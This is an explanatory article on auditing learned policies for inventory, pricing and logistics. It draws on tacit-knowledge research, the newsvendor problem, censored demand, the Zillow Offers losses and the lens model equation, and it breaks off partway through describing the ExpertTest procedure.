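# Auditing Machine Decisions in Inventory, Pricing and Logistics When the Reasons Cannot Be Fully Stated

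## What is being audited, and why asking for reasons may not be enough

Retailers, online marketplaces and freight companies use trained computer models to decide how much stock to buy, what to charge and how to move goods. These models act on regularities they find in past data. Some of those regularities are unknown to everyone in the company, and the system's output doesn't fully describe them. An audit is a check of the system's decisions by someone who neither built nor runs it, and it produces a finding backed by evidence. Auditors usually begin by asking for the reasons behind a decision, but for these systems the reasons may be incomplete, wrong or missing.

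A retailer's system might order 1,400 umbrellas when the buyer in charge of the category, going by the season, a planned promotion and recent sales, would order 900. Nothing the buyer can see accounts for the other 500. The system may have found a real pattern, perhaps a mix of weather, local events and purchases of other goods that tends to come before a rush on umbrellas. It may also have fitted noise or used a broken data feed, and the buyer can't tell which from the order alone.

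The system in this example is a learned policy, a trained model that maps the current situation to an action, such as an order quantity, a price or a route. The buyer based the figure of 900 on stated factors, which are inputs and reasons that people can name and check. The audit has to address the gap between the learned policy and the stated factors.

### Knowledge that its holder cannot state

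People also act on patterns they cannot spell out. The best-known account of this is by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, who summarized it in 1966 as "we can know more than we can tell". His earlier *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins with skills. A cyclist keeps her balance without being able to say how, and may even have "an entirely wrong or grossly imperfect idea of it" while riding perfectly well. Recognizing a face works the same way, and so does much medical diagnosis, which students learn at the bedside because the textbook list of symptoms is not enough.

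In an experiment that Polanyi cites, subjects watched nonsense syllables flash by, and an electric shock followed some of them. The subjects soon began to anticipate the shock when one of those syllables appeared, but when asked which syllables came before a shock, they named the wrong ones. An auditor who only interviewed them would have concluded that they had learned nothing, even though comparing their anticipations with the shocks would have shown that they had learned a good deal.

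Polanyi thought such knowledge could sometimes be made explicit. Motion studies can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, and subjects who found out which syllables brought the shock could then watch for them deliberately. Tacit pattern knowledge is therefore a matter of degree. Here the term means learned regularities that improve a judgment but that the judge, human or machine, cannot fully state.

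The economics paper *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* interprets five decades of computerization using the gap between what people know and what they can make explicit. Programmers who write rules by hand can give a machine only what somebody can spell out. Machine learning avoids that limit because the model draws its rules from examples. This can reverse Polanyi's situation, with the machine using a pattern that the person overseeing it does not know.

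Photographs of the retina supply a clean case. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images*, trained networks to tell a patient's sex from pictures of eyes with diabetic disease, a task at which ophthalmologists do no better than chance. The better network got 69% of the test pictures right. The researchers then made heat maps of the regions that mattered most to its answers. For women these were mostly the macula, the central area of the retina, and for men the optic disc and the outlying blood vessels. A heat map shows where the network's answer comes from without showing what it is about that place that counts, and the features themselves stayed unclear. (In healthy eyes, earlier work had identified several differences between the sexes, so here too some of the pattern can be recovered.)

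A model that relies on a pattern nobody can identify may also fail in unexpected cases. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, found that their model was right for 85.4% of healthy eyes but only 69.4% of eyes with disease of the fovea, the centre of the macula. Clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas, so they had little basis for predicting this drop.

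Sometimes people can learn what the machine has learned. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself, and gave examples of them to four of the world's top grandmasters. All four did better afterwards. The sample was small, though, and the method looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form. It also took elite players and a fixed period of study, which a buyer with several thousand products to order does not have.

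A learned policy resembles Polanyi's cyclist only up to a point. The cyclist has no access to the details her balance depends on, whereas a company can print out every number inside its model. But the company lacks a translation of those numbers into terms a buyer could use.

### Which obstacle stands in the way

"The model is a black box" can mean several things, and the remedies differ. Selbst and Barocas (2018) separate four obstacles in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, all of which could apply to the umbrella order.

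The model may be secret, as when a software vendor sells an ordering system but refuses to disclose how it works. Or reading the model may take specialist skill, so that a company's data scientist can understand the code but its buyer can't. Selbst and Barocas point out that neither obstacle is unique to machine learning, since companies kept trade secrets and wrote unreadable procedures long before it. A company can address secrecy by negotiating access rights in the contract, and lack of skill by hiring someone who can read the model.

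An inscrutable model is harder to audit. The vendor has disclosed everything and the data scientist has read it, but the rules are too numerous and entangled for anyone to work through them and predict what the model will do. According to Selbst and Barocas, people find a model easier to follow when it has few variables and its output changes steadily with each input, always moves in the same direction and makes no sudden jumps. Even a policy with only two inputs is difficult to keep in mind if it raises the umbrella order with rain up to some point, lowers it beyond that, and reverses both effects during school holidays.

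The last obstacle is that a rule can be readable and still have no apparent explanation. Suppose the data scientist reports that the policy orders more umbrellas about ten days after sales of garden hoses fall. The rule is easy to understand, but nobody can say why it should hold or whether it will continue to hold. Selbst and Barocas call such rules nonintuitive rather than counterintuitive, because people have no expectation for them to contradict. They also think insisting on causes instead of correlations would not help, since the real causes of human behavior can be just as strange.

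An inscrutable model needs a usable description of its rules, whereas a nonintuitive one needs an account of why the rules are what they are. Most explanation software is designed to describe the rules. The buyer then judges them by common sense, which works when they are plainly good or plainly silly. But common sense can't settle whether to trust what Selbst and Barocas call "true patterns that exceed human imagination", which are what make a learned policy worth paying for. If the buyer vetoes every order that seems odd, the company ends up ordering the 900 it could have ordered without the system.

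Selbst and Barocas want companies to document how they developed a model, including the alternatives they rejected. Their main cases are decisions about people, such as credit, where the legal question is whether the basis of a decision is acceptable as well as whether it predicts. Stock decisions are easier in this respect because they concern goods, not people who may have a right to an explanation, and the company can, at least in principle, measure the results.

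### What would make 1,400 the right order

The right order depends on costs as well as on demand. Suppose each sale missed by running out costs the shop $9 and each leftover umbrella costs $1. Let *p* be the chance that the umbrellas already in the order will cover demand. One more umbrella then has probability *p* of going unsold, which costs $1, and probability 1 − *p* of selling, which saves $9. Adding it is worthwhile as long as 9 × (1 − *p*) is greater than *p*, which means *p* must be below 0.9. The best order is therefore the 90th percentile of demand, the quantity that demand stays within nine times out of ten.

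In general, the percentile is the cost of being one unit short divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of having one unit too many, which here is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after the seller who must buy the day's papers before knowing how many will sell. When a company has information about the coming period, the rule applies to demand given that information, as *Optimal Feature-Based Newsvendor Policies under Censored Demand* (van der Haar, Willems and colleagues, 2026) sets out.

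An order that follows this rule differs from a forecast of sales. If the buyer's 900 had been a best guess at demand, it could have been fully consistent with the system's order of 1,400, so an auditor should rule out that possibility before looking for hidden patterns. In the umbrella example the disagreement is real, because both figures are estimates of the 90th percentile of demand: 900 from the stated factors and 1,400 from the learned policy.

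Leftover stock therefore also proves very little. A policy that is exactly right will have umbrellas left over about nine times in ten. If 1,000 customers turn up, the order of 900 misses 100 sales and costs $900, while the order of 1,400 leaves 400 umbrellas and costs $400. The larger order is cheaper whenever demand exceeds 950. It was not the best possible order, since 1,100 would have cost only $100, but a manager would be wrong to fault the system just because 400 umbrellas were left over.

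Companies order most goods more than once. A common rule is the base-stock policy, under which the company sets a target and orders enough to bring total stock, including deliveries on the way, up to it. If the target is 1,400 umbrellas and the company has 500 on the shelves and 300 on a truck, it orders 600. *DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes Alibaba's ordering system, in which a neural network can set the target and the system subtracts existing stock to get the order. An auditor can therefore check the stock count separately from the judgment about demand.

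### Demand that nobody recorded

A shop that stocks 900 umbrellas and sells them all records sales of 900, whether 901 people wanted one or 2,000 did. Demand that goes unrecorded because a product has sold out is called censored demand. The ordering rule makes the problem worse because it depends on the 90th percentile of demand, and van der Haar and colleagues note that past stockouts are most likely to have hidden the upper percentiles.

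There is reason to doubt the buyer's 900 too. If the shop has never stocked more than 900 umbrellas, a week in which 1,300 people came for one would appear in its records as at most 900 sales, and demand would seem never to exceed 900. The learned policy has the same problem unless its builders found a way to estimate how many customers left without an umbrella.

More data of the same kind does not fix this. *What is the Value of Censored Data?* (Kumar and Mouchtaki, 2026) shows that when every past order stayed below some level, two demand patterns that differ only above it produce identical records, however long the records are. A few deliberately large orders help a great deal. The paper calculates the worst-case gap between the lowest achievable cost and the cost of ordering with a standard statistical correction for cut-off observations. With 50 past observations, replacing one censored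 observation with one from an order large enough to reveal all demand cut that gap by about 23.5%, and replacing five cut it by about 61%. These calculations are for a simplified one-product problem, so a real shop should not expect those exact percentages. Still, they give an auditor reason to ask whether the company has ever stocked enough umbrellas to find out how many it could sell.

Corrections for censoring also depend on an assumption. Van der Haar and colleagues assume that, after accounting for the recorded features, the size of a past order was unrelated to demand. This assumption fails if a big display by the door tempts people into buying umbrellas, or if a good buyer used to order more on a hunch that was never recorded. A buyer's tacit knowledge can therefore distort the data from which the machine learns. Without this assumption or a substitute, the records are not enough to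 determine what demand was.

### Inventory, pricing and logistics

The same questions arise for prices and routes, on different clocks.

| | What the system decides | How often | When the result comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | How much of each product to order for each site | Typically every few days or every week | After the goods arrive and sell, often weeks later |
| Pricing | The price of each product, sometimes by place or hour | From many times a day online to weekly or less in shops | Sales within hours or days; lost customer loyalty over months |
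| Logistics | Which warehouse, carrier, load and route to use | For each shipment or each day, with changes on the road | Cost and arrival time within hours or days |

For inventory, Xie and colleagues give typical review intervals of 4 or 7 days and delivery times of 5 or 7 days. If both are 7 days, an order placed today arrives in a week and has to last another week, so its full result takes two weeks to appear. An online pricing system may produce thousands of results in that time, so statistical checks can work quickly, but no person could read each decision before it takes effect. In all three fields, the company observes only the result of the action it took. It never learns how many umbrellas it would have sold at a lower price, or when the truck would have arrived by the other road.

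### What an audit can examine

An auditor who cannot get a full statement of reasons can still examine the conditions under which the policy learned, any explanations it produces, the results of its decisions and the limits on what it may do.

For the umbrellas, checking the learning conditions means asking whether the training data included enough earlier rushes, with enough stock on the shelves to record them, for the system to learn a pattern. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein ask something similar of human experts before trusting their intuition. If the system's printout attributes the order to a forecast of rain, the auditor can test that reason by running the policy again with a dry forecast and seeing whether the order of 1,400 changes. To judge results, the auditor can check whether ordering far more than the stated factors called for saved money across several hundred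 such orders, since a single delivery of umbrellas is too little evidence.

Limits on action can be applied without deciding who is right. Compared with an order of 900, the order of 1,400 can cost at most $500 more, if all 500 extra umbrellas go unsold at a loss of $1 each. If the customers come, it can save up to $4,500. A buyer who doesn't know why the order includes the extra umbrellas could reasonably approve it on those figures. The same buyer could reasonably stop an order for 14,000, where the possible extra loss is $13,100.

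## When learned intuition deserves trust

Even when a system can't give its reasons, an auditor can ask whether it had a fair chance to learn. Psychologists developed this test for people. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein tried to determine when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman worked in the heuristics and biases tradition and had spent much of his career on experiments in which intuitive judgment went wrong. Klein came from naturalistic decision making, whose researchers study experts at work and tend to admire them. The two expected to disagree on many issues but agreed on most.

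### Firefighters and stock pickers

Klein's early research was on commanders of firefighting companies, who have no time to draw up a list of options. The commanders usually thought of only one option, not the two that Klein and his colleagues had expected them to compare. They recognized the situation from more than a decade of real and imagined fires, and a plausible action came to mind. They then imagined carrying it out. If it seemed likely to work, they did it. If it had a flaw, they changed it, and if they couldn't easily fix it, they moved on to the next most plausible action. Klein calls this the recognition-primed decision model. Much of the knowledge it relies on is tacit, so a commander can feel that a house is dangerous without knowing which signs prompted the feeling.

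Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive. The nurses couldn't at first explain how, but researchers identified a range of cues by asking them about specific incidents. Some of the cues were new to the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

Kahneman's skepticism began with his own mistakes. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell how each would turn out. Results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident. Stock pickers are the standard example on his side of the argument. If public information could predict that a share would rise, buyers would already have bid up its price, so a trader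 has very little to learn from, even over a long career.

Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with valid cues, meaning identifiable signs that have a stable relationship to what happens next. It also needs a judge who has had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. The judge's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it depends largely on whether the information fits together, so flimsy but repetitive evidence can make a judge very confident. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

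A valid environment can still be uncertain. The umbrella order is a bet like those in poker, where good players lose many hands but their skill improves their bets.

Kahneman and Klein still differed, mostly in attitude, and had different hunches about how often intuition fails. When staff resist a formula meant to replace their judgment, Kahneman usually sees an obstacle to overcome, while Klein sees a reason to doubt the formula. Kahneman once wrote on Edge, a website for essays by scientists, that he thought Klein "somewhat biased in favor of raw intuition". A company faces the same disagreement when conditions are only partly favorable and it must decide whether the burden of proof falls on the buyer's judgment or the system's.

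### Four questions about how the system learned

Kahneman and Klein also list what an algorithm needs before it can replace human judgment, including an outcome that people can measure reliably, a body of similar cases, and a low chance that changing conditions will make the algorithm obsolete. Together with their conditions for human intuition, this list suggests four questions for an auditor.

1. Do the available signals predict the outcome? The auditor can hold back the most recent months of data and compare the system's errors on them with those of a simple rule, such as repeating last year's sales for the same week. If the system does no better, the auditor has no evidence that it learned anything useful beyond the rule.
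2. Was the feedback prompt and unambiguous? The auditor traces how a result gets from the shop floor into the training data, how long that takes, what goes missing on the way and what else could have produced the same figure.
3. Does the case resemble the training cases? Two years of daily sales contain 730 days but only two Christmases. A large data set can therefore hold very few examples of the situation at hand.
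4. Did the system's own actions change the data? The auditor looks for places where a decision affects the records that will later train the system.

The question about the system's own actions comes from the psychologist Robin Hogarth's idea of wicked environments, where experience teaches the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early 20th-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands, and so gave them the disease he had predicted, which would have made his record of correct predictions look excellent.

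### Restocking, markdowns, routes and one-off deals

Weekly replenishment of an ordinary grocery item does well on most of these questions. Season, promotions and recent sales usually predict much of next week's demand, and each shop adds 52 examples a year for each product. Feedback is the weak point because demand is censored in weeks when the product sells out.

Suppose 60, 80, 100, 120 or 140 people want the product each week, with equal probability. A crude policy uses average recorded sales as its forecast of demand and stocks that amount. Even if the stock level starts at the true average demand of 100, it will drift downward.

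| Forecast and stock | Average recorded sales | Average forecast error, judged by recorded sales | Average number of customers turned away each week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 88 | 12 | 12 |
| 88 | 81 | 7 | 19 |
| 81 | 77 | 4 | 23 |

With 100 in stock, the till records only 100 sales in the weeks when 120 or 140 people came, which pulls the average down to 88. The policy then stocks 88, loses more sales and lowers its forecast again. Its measured error shrinks at every step while the number of disappointed customers nearly doubles. An auditor who looked only at forecast accuracy would think the policy was improving. Real systems are usually less crude, but an auditor still has to check how they treat weeks when the product sold out.

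Slow results also make it harder to learn good intuition. If the shop orders winter coats in March and sells them until February, it gets one result a year, and a mild winter or a rival's closure could explain that result as well as the order does. After ten years, the shop has only ten results to learn from, some of them from market conditions that no longer hold.

Markdown pricing, the cutting of prices to clear stock, gives results in days, but the price affects the demand the system was trying to predict. Say the system forecasts that 20 coats will sell at $100, cuts the price to $70 and sells 50, for $3,500. If the forecast was right, keeping the full price would have brought in $2,000, so the cut gained $1,500 (ignoring anything the unsold coats might fetch later). If 45 people would have paid $100, the cut lost $1,000, but the sales records would be the same.

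The damage can also build up over time. Customers who learn that coats get cheaper in January may stop buying them in December, which makes the next forecast of weak full-price sales come true, much as the physician's predictions did. The company can't detect this by collecting more data under the same policy. It needs to set some prices at random.

Delivery routing is closer to firefighting. Distance, time of day and weather help predict arrival times, trips repeat constantly, and the actual arrival time is known within hours. The cause of a late arrival is not always clear, since the truck may have been stuck in traffic or waiting at the customer's loading dock. The system's choices can also lock in a mistake. Suppose one road takes 30 minutes and another takes 25, but a bad day has left the system with an estimate of 40 for the faster one. The system will keep choosing the slower road,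 so no trip will correct the estimate. New trips usually resemble past ones, but that can change overnight when a bridge closes. A large fleet may also congest the roads its system recommends.

A one-off purchase fails nearly every question. If a bankrupt supplier makes a retailer a take-it-or-leave-it offer of 20,000 patio heaters at a low price, the system may have plenty of data on patio heaters but little or none on selling that many at once, which will itself push the price down. Feedback comes only after the decision and can improve only some later, different deal. A short record of success means little, because a system that guessed, with an even chance of being right each time, would get at least four out of five such deals right almost 19% of the time. The retailer should judge the stated case for the deal and how much it can afford to lose, and give the system's unexplained judgment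 little weight.

### How a model differs from an experienced person

Kahneman and Klein's conditions describe how people learn, and they apply only partly to machines. An algorithm can be useful in an environment too irregular for people to develop skill, because it can detect weak regularities that people miss and it applies them consistently, whereas people often judge the same case differently on different days. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in clinical psychology and medicine, that compared human predictions with mechanical ones. The mechanical predictions were better in 63 studies, the human predictions were better in 8, and the two were about equal in 65. Algorithms also tend to do better than people in highly predictable settings, where a person's attention occasionally lapses.

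Engineers can also train a model on far more cases than any buyer sees in a career, so an auditor shouldn't reject a system merely because a human expert could not have learned the task. But weak regularities allow only limited accuracy, and the amount risked on each decision has to reflect that.

People have the advantage when a case is new. Kahneman and Klein count the ability to recognize an anomaly as a mark of real expertise. Some physicians notice when a patient fits no familiar category and start a deliberate search for the diagnosis, and logistics specialists typically resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. An ordinary predictive model returns a number for any inputs. If the umbrella system gets data from a week with a citywide transit strike, it will still produce an order, and the figure of 1,400 will not show that the training data contained no strikes. Engineers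 can add a separate check that flags unfamiliar inputs, but it can detect only differences that appear in the data. If the system has no field for strikes, the data from a strike week may look normal.

People can't reliably tell when to trust their intuition either. Kahneman and Klein use the term "fractionated expertise" for professionals who are skilled at some tasks but not at others that look similar. A financial analyst may judge a company's commercial prospects well but be unable to tell whether its shares are underpriced. Often neither the analyst nor an observer can tell where the skill stops.

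### Zillow's home-buying business

Zillow, an American property website, lost a lot of money at this kind of boundary. In 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, a business that bought homes for cash, renovated them and resold them. It announced in November 2021 that it would close the business. The company was already known for the Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's current value. Zillow's *Form 10-K* for 2021, its annual report to the US securities regulator, gives the Zestimate a median error of 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for other homes.

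According to the same filing, the segment that contained Zillow Offers and a small closing-services business lost $881.5 million before tax in 2021, after losing $320.3 million in 2020. The 2021 loss includes $407.9 million in write-downs on homes that Zillow had bought for more than it later expected to get for them. In November 2021, Zillow reported a third-quarter write-down of $304 million and predicted another $240 million to $265 million of losses on homes in the fourth quarter, but its year-end results show that the actual fourth-quarter losses were lower.

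Zillow's management blamed forecasting. On the November 2021 earnings call, chief executive Rich Barton said the business had depended on predicting home prices three to six months ahead. Zillow had aimed to make or lose no more than 2% on each home, and historical data and simulations had made it confident that it could. It made 5.76% per home before interest in the second quarter of 2021, but expected to lose between 5% and 7% in the fourth.

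The profit was also a warning, since much of it came from prices rising faster than Zillow had forecast. The finance chief, Allen Parker, said on the call that Zillow's forecasts had lagged behind the boom early in the year, that the company then decided to buy faster, and that price growth slowed sharply in the second half. Prices were still rising, but by less than Zillow had expected.

Estimating a home's value today is a different skill from predicting the market's direction, so the Zestimate's published accuracy is weak evidence of skill at forecasting. Errors on individual homes partly cancel out across thousands of purchases, but a wrong market forecast affects every home at once. On the average home Zillow sold in 2021, at about $387,600, the 2% margin came to less than $8,000.

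Investors who sued Zillow gave a different account, in which people overrode the model. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group* (2022), from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, sets out their allegations. Zillow had missed its buying targets and concluded that it was "under-modeling" the rise in prices. It then started "Project Ketchup", under which managers added systematic "overlays" to the prices set by the algorithm and pricing analysts. The overlays allegedly averaged 4% to 8% between about June and August 2021. (The same court's *Jaeger v Zillow Order Granting Class Certification Motion* (2024) puts them at up to 7%.) Purchases rose from an average of 1,823 homes a quarter in the two quarters before the overlays to 7,359 in the three quarters after they began.

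The investors also claimed that Zillow tried to recover the extra cost by paying contractors less for renovations. Contractors began to refuse the work, and unsold homes piled up. Zillow acknowledged a backlog but attributed it to shortages of labor and supplies.

None of the investors' claims has been proved. In 2022 the judge had to accept the allegations as true when deciding whether the case could proceed. *Zillow agrees to pay $212.5M to settle investor lawsuit* (Bishop, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the company had agreed to a settlement, which still needed the court's approval. If the court approves it, there will be no trial to test the evidence. Even a verdict might not have shown how much of the loss was due to the model and how much to the managers, because the suit was about whether Zillow misled its shareholders.

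The overlays of 4% to 8% were roughly as large as the 5% to 7% that Zillow expected to lose on each home in the fourth quarter, so they could account for much of the loss per home. But the expected loss also included holding and selling costs, and without the overlays many owners would have turned Zillow down, so the company would have bought fewer homes rather than the same ones for less. The model's errors were also partly why managers added the overlays. Its estimates had been too low in the spring, and the overlays meant to correct them were still in force when the market slowed.

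Asking the four questions would have raised concerns before the losses appeared. The signals were good for estimating current home values but weak for predicting the market's direction. According to Barton, the boom was unprecedented, so the training data held nothing like it. Feedback took three to six months, and at the new pace Zillow would buy roughly 7,400 to 14,700 homes before learning how the first had sold. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032 in the third quarter.

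Zillow's offers also affected which homes it bought. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer accepted it. An owner who knows about a damp basement the model missed has more reason to accept, so the homes Zillow bought would tend to be ones it had overvalued. An accuracy figure for all homes would not show this.

Zillow argued in court that there was "no distinction" between adjusting its models and adding an overlay. The seller sees the same offer either way, but an auditor needs to distinguish the two. If Zillow had recorded the model's estimate, the analyst's change, the overlay and the final sale price for every home, anyone with access to those records could have worked out how much error each step added or removed. The remedies also differ. Engineers can retrain a model that lags behind the market, but an overlay that managers set to reach a purchase target reflects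 how many homes the company wants and is not evidence of what any of them will sell for.

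## Measuring how much of a judgment stated factors explain

Even a system with every opportunity to learn may do little more than apply season, promotions and recent sales. The method for measuring how much more it does comes from research on human judgment, including managers' decisions. Bowman (1963), in *Consistency and Optimality in Managerial Decision Making*, studied how companies set production and employment levels, and wrote simple equations for those decisions. He took the weights in the equations from the managers' own past decisions, instead of calculating the best rule from the company's costs, as was usual. If a manager had typically raised output by 60 cases for every 100 extra cases in the sales forecast, the forecast got a weight of 0.6.

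*Utilization of an Executive Decision Game to Test Bowman's Managerial Coefficient Theory* (Remus, 1974) lists ice cream, chocolate, candy and paint plants around Boston among the test cases. Bowman thought that managers who followed the equation would do better than they had without it, even though it contained only their own habits.

### How a copy can beat the original

Bowman argued that experienced managers give the right weight to each factor on average, but moods and irrelevant events push individual decisions off course. If the cost of a mistake grows with the square of its size, the average loss is proportional to the bias squared plus the variance. Bias is the gap between the manager's average decision and the best one, and variance measures the scatter around that average. For a manager whose output averages 30 cases too high, with a standard deviation of 50, bias adds 900 units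 to the average loss and scatter adds 2,500. The equation keeps the bias but removes the scatter, which cuts the loss by almost three quarters. Remus shows that scatter costs more than bias whenever the bias is smaller than one standard deviation.

The weak point is the assumption that scatter is noise. *Extensions of Bowman's Theory on Managerial Decision-Making* (Kunreuther, 1969) compared an average rule with an electronics company's actual production plans. The rule did considerably better than the managers' first plans, which they made with little information about future sales, but clearly worse than the plans they revised using reliable sales information for particular items. Some of the managers' departures from habit were then well founded, and the rule discarded these along with the noise. Remus found that weaker players in a student business game were more biased as well as more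 erratic, so bias may matter more than Bowman supposed.

Psychologists found the same effect in other professions and called it bootstrapping, a term statisticians use for something else. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies covering 52 tasks. In 42 of the tasks, an equation fitted to people's judgments predicted the outcome better than the people did. The average gain was a modest 0.07 on the correlation scale, where 1 is perfect prediction. It was 0.12 for novices and only 0.03 for experts, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the ten business tasks, which included forecasting advertising sales and judging whether a firm could repay a loan, the gain was 0.02. Correcting for measurement error raised the overall estimate, but on the uncorrected figures, replacing an experienced buyer with an equation fitted to the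 buyer's own judgments would improve predictions very little.

### Surrogate models

A surrogate model applies Bowman's method to a machine. The auditor collects a few thousand of the system's past forecasts or stock targets, as they stood before any human override, along with the values of the stated factors at the time. The auditor then fits a simple equation or short decision tree that predicts the system's output from those factors, and tests it on decisions not used in the fitting. The surrogate describes the system's overall policy, whereas a feature-attribution explanation divides a single decision among its inputs.

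A good overall fit can be misleading, because a surrogate that accounts for 95% of the variation in umbrella orders may match hundreds of ordinary weeks and still miss every order like the one for 1,400. The auditor should therefore sort the decisions by how far they depart from the surrogate and examine the largest departures separately.

Bowman's result does not necessarily apply to learned policies. Many of them are deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same order and there is no inconsistency for a surrogate to smooth away. Such a policy departs from its surrogate because it uses inputs the surrogate lacks or patterns too complicated for the surrogate to copy. These departures may still be worthless, because the system can fit noise in its training data and then apply that noise consistently. A second model is needed to test whether the departures have any value.

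The auditor fits this second model to actual demand, using the same stated factors. Kaufmann and Wittmann similarly distinguish models of how information related to past outcomes from models of how a human judge combines that information. Comparing the two models' weights can reveal a specific fault. If a promotion adds 300 umbrellas to the system's forecast but only 150 to demand, the system overreacts to promotions. The auditor can also compare errors on weeks not used to fit either model. Suppose the results are as follows.

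| Forecast | Average error, in umbrellas |
|---|---|
| Surrogate, fitted to the system's forecasts | 160 |
| Outcome model, fitted to demand | 140 |
| The system itself | 110 |

The system's departures from its own surrogate reduce the error by 50 umbrellas, so they are useful. Better weights on the stated factors would have reduced it by only 20. If the system's own error had been 180, its departures would have been increasing the error, and the company could have saved money by switching to the surrogate, much as Bowman advised managers to do.

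The system may also beat a simple outcome model only because that model is too simple. The auditor should try a more flexible model on the same factors before concluding that the system uses outside information. If the flexible model also reaches an error of 110, the system's advantage probably comes from combining season, promotions and recent sales in complicated ways.

### The lens model equation

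The two models fit together in an equation that psychologists have used since 1964 to analyze human judgment. It belongs to the lens model of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, in which a person sees the outcome only through a set of cues, as if through a lens. Here the cues are the stated factors. The auditor runs one regression that predicts the outcome from the factors and another that predicts the judgment from the same factors. The accuracy of the judgment is then

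r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

The last column below gives averages from *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), which pooled 259 judgment settings from 78 papers.

| Term | Definition | Example | Average in Karelaia and Hogarth |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judgments and the outcomes | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Re | Correlation between the outcomes and the outcome regression's predictions, or how predictable the outcome is from the stated factors | 0.70 | 0.79 |
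| Rs | Correlation between the judgments and the judgment regression's predictions, or how closely the judge follows a fixed weighting of the stated factors | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| G | Correlation between the predictions of the two regressions, or how well the judge's weights match the right ones | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| C | Correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any set of judgments and outcomes. Each regression splits its target into a part that the factors predict and a remainder that is uncorrelated with the factors. Judgments can therefore agree with outcomes only through the predicted parts, which the first term measures, or through the remainders, which the second term measures.

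In the example, the first term is 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 0.53. The square roots are about 0.71 and 0.60, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.71 × 0.60, or about 0.17. The total is about 0.70, and the regressions on the stated factors do not account for roughly a quarter of it.

G × Re gives the accuracy of the judge's surrogate, because a surrogate applies the judge's weights without deviation. Here it is 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67, so replacing this system with its surrogate would reduce accuracy. If C were zero, the system's accuracy would fall to 0.53 and the surrogate would be the better choice. The two are equally accurate when C is about 0.31. For the average human judge in Karelaia and Hogarth, the surrogate's accuracy is 0.64, compared with 0.55 for the judge.

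The example system and a plain regression of demand on the stated factors both reach 0.70, but each captures something about demand that the other misses. A regression that used the stated factors and the system's judgment together would reach about 0.76. An auditor who compared only the accuracy of the two would miss this gain and see little reason to keep the system.

### What C can and cannot show

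C is positive when the system's forecasts tend to differ from its surrogate's in the same direction as actual demand differs from the outcome model's predictions. Suppose the system forecasts 500 more umbrellas than its surrogate would, and demand then comes in 400 above the outcome model's prediction. One such week may be luck. If this happens regularly, and forecasts below the surrogate's also tend to precede demand below the outcome model's prediction, then the system has valid information that the two regressions lack.

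That information need not be mysterious. If the auditor leaves the local events calendar off the list of factors and the system reads it, everything the system gains from the calendar goes into C. So does any valid use of a stated factor that a straight line cannot capture, such as rain raising demand on working days and lowering it in school holidays. Karelaia and Hogarth found the same with people. C averaged 0.03 when experimenters handed judges the cues and 0.13 when judges had to find or assess the cues themselves, which suggests that they were using information the researchers had not recorded. It averaged 0.17 in studies of experts and 0.03 in studies of novices. (Many laboratory papers gave no value for C, and the averages count those as zero.)

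An auditor should therefore always report C with the list of factors included in the regressions. It also helps to add factors and see how C changes. If C falls from 0.40 to 0.10 once both regressions include the events calendar and a rain-by-holiday term, most of the apparent tacit knowledge was ordinary knowledge that nobody had written down. If C is still larger than chance would produce after the company has added every factor it can name, the remainder may reflect a tacit pattern. In a sample of 100 weeks, C will typically differ from zero by about 0.1 even when there is no real connection.

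Censored demand can produce a positive C even when the orders reflect no knowledge of demand. For example, 1,300 people might want an umbrella in each of two weeks with the same stated factors. The shop records 900 sales in the week it stocks 900 umbrellas and 1,300 sales in the week it stocks 1,400. The larger order goes with higher sales only because stock capped sales in the first week. The auditor therefore has to use weeks with enough stock to meet demand, preferably weeks the company chose in advance to overstock.

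The equation also has limitations. Correlation ignores a constant error, so a system that always forecasts 500 umbrellas too many scores as well as one that is right on average. Karelaia and Hogarth point out that the method also treats errors in both directions as equally bad. That is wrong for a shop that loses $9 on a missed sale and $1 on a leftover umbrella. *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* criticizes this whole line of research because the regressions describe how well a judge performs, not how the judge reaches a judgment. A surrogate can therefore match a system's forecasts closely and still work in a completely different way.

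### ExpertTest

A newer method, ExpertTest, does not rely on a linear model. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) introduces it to test whether experts add anything that no algorithm could extract from the recorded data. The test starts by assuming that they don't. If so, then among cases with identical records, it should make no difference which of the expert's predictions goes with which case.

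1. Choose the recorded factors, and pair up cases that are identical on them or as close as possible.
2. Calculate the expert's total error, or loss, on the paired cases.
3. For each pair, toss a coin. If it comes up heads, swap the two predictions. Then recalculate the total loss.
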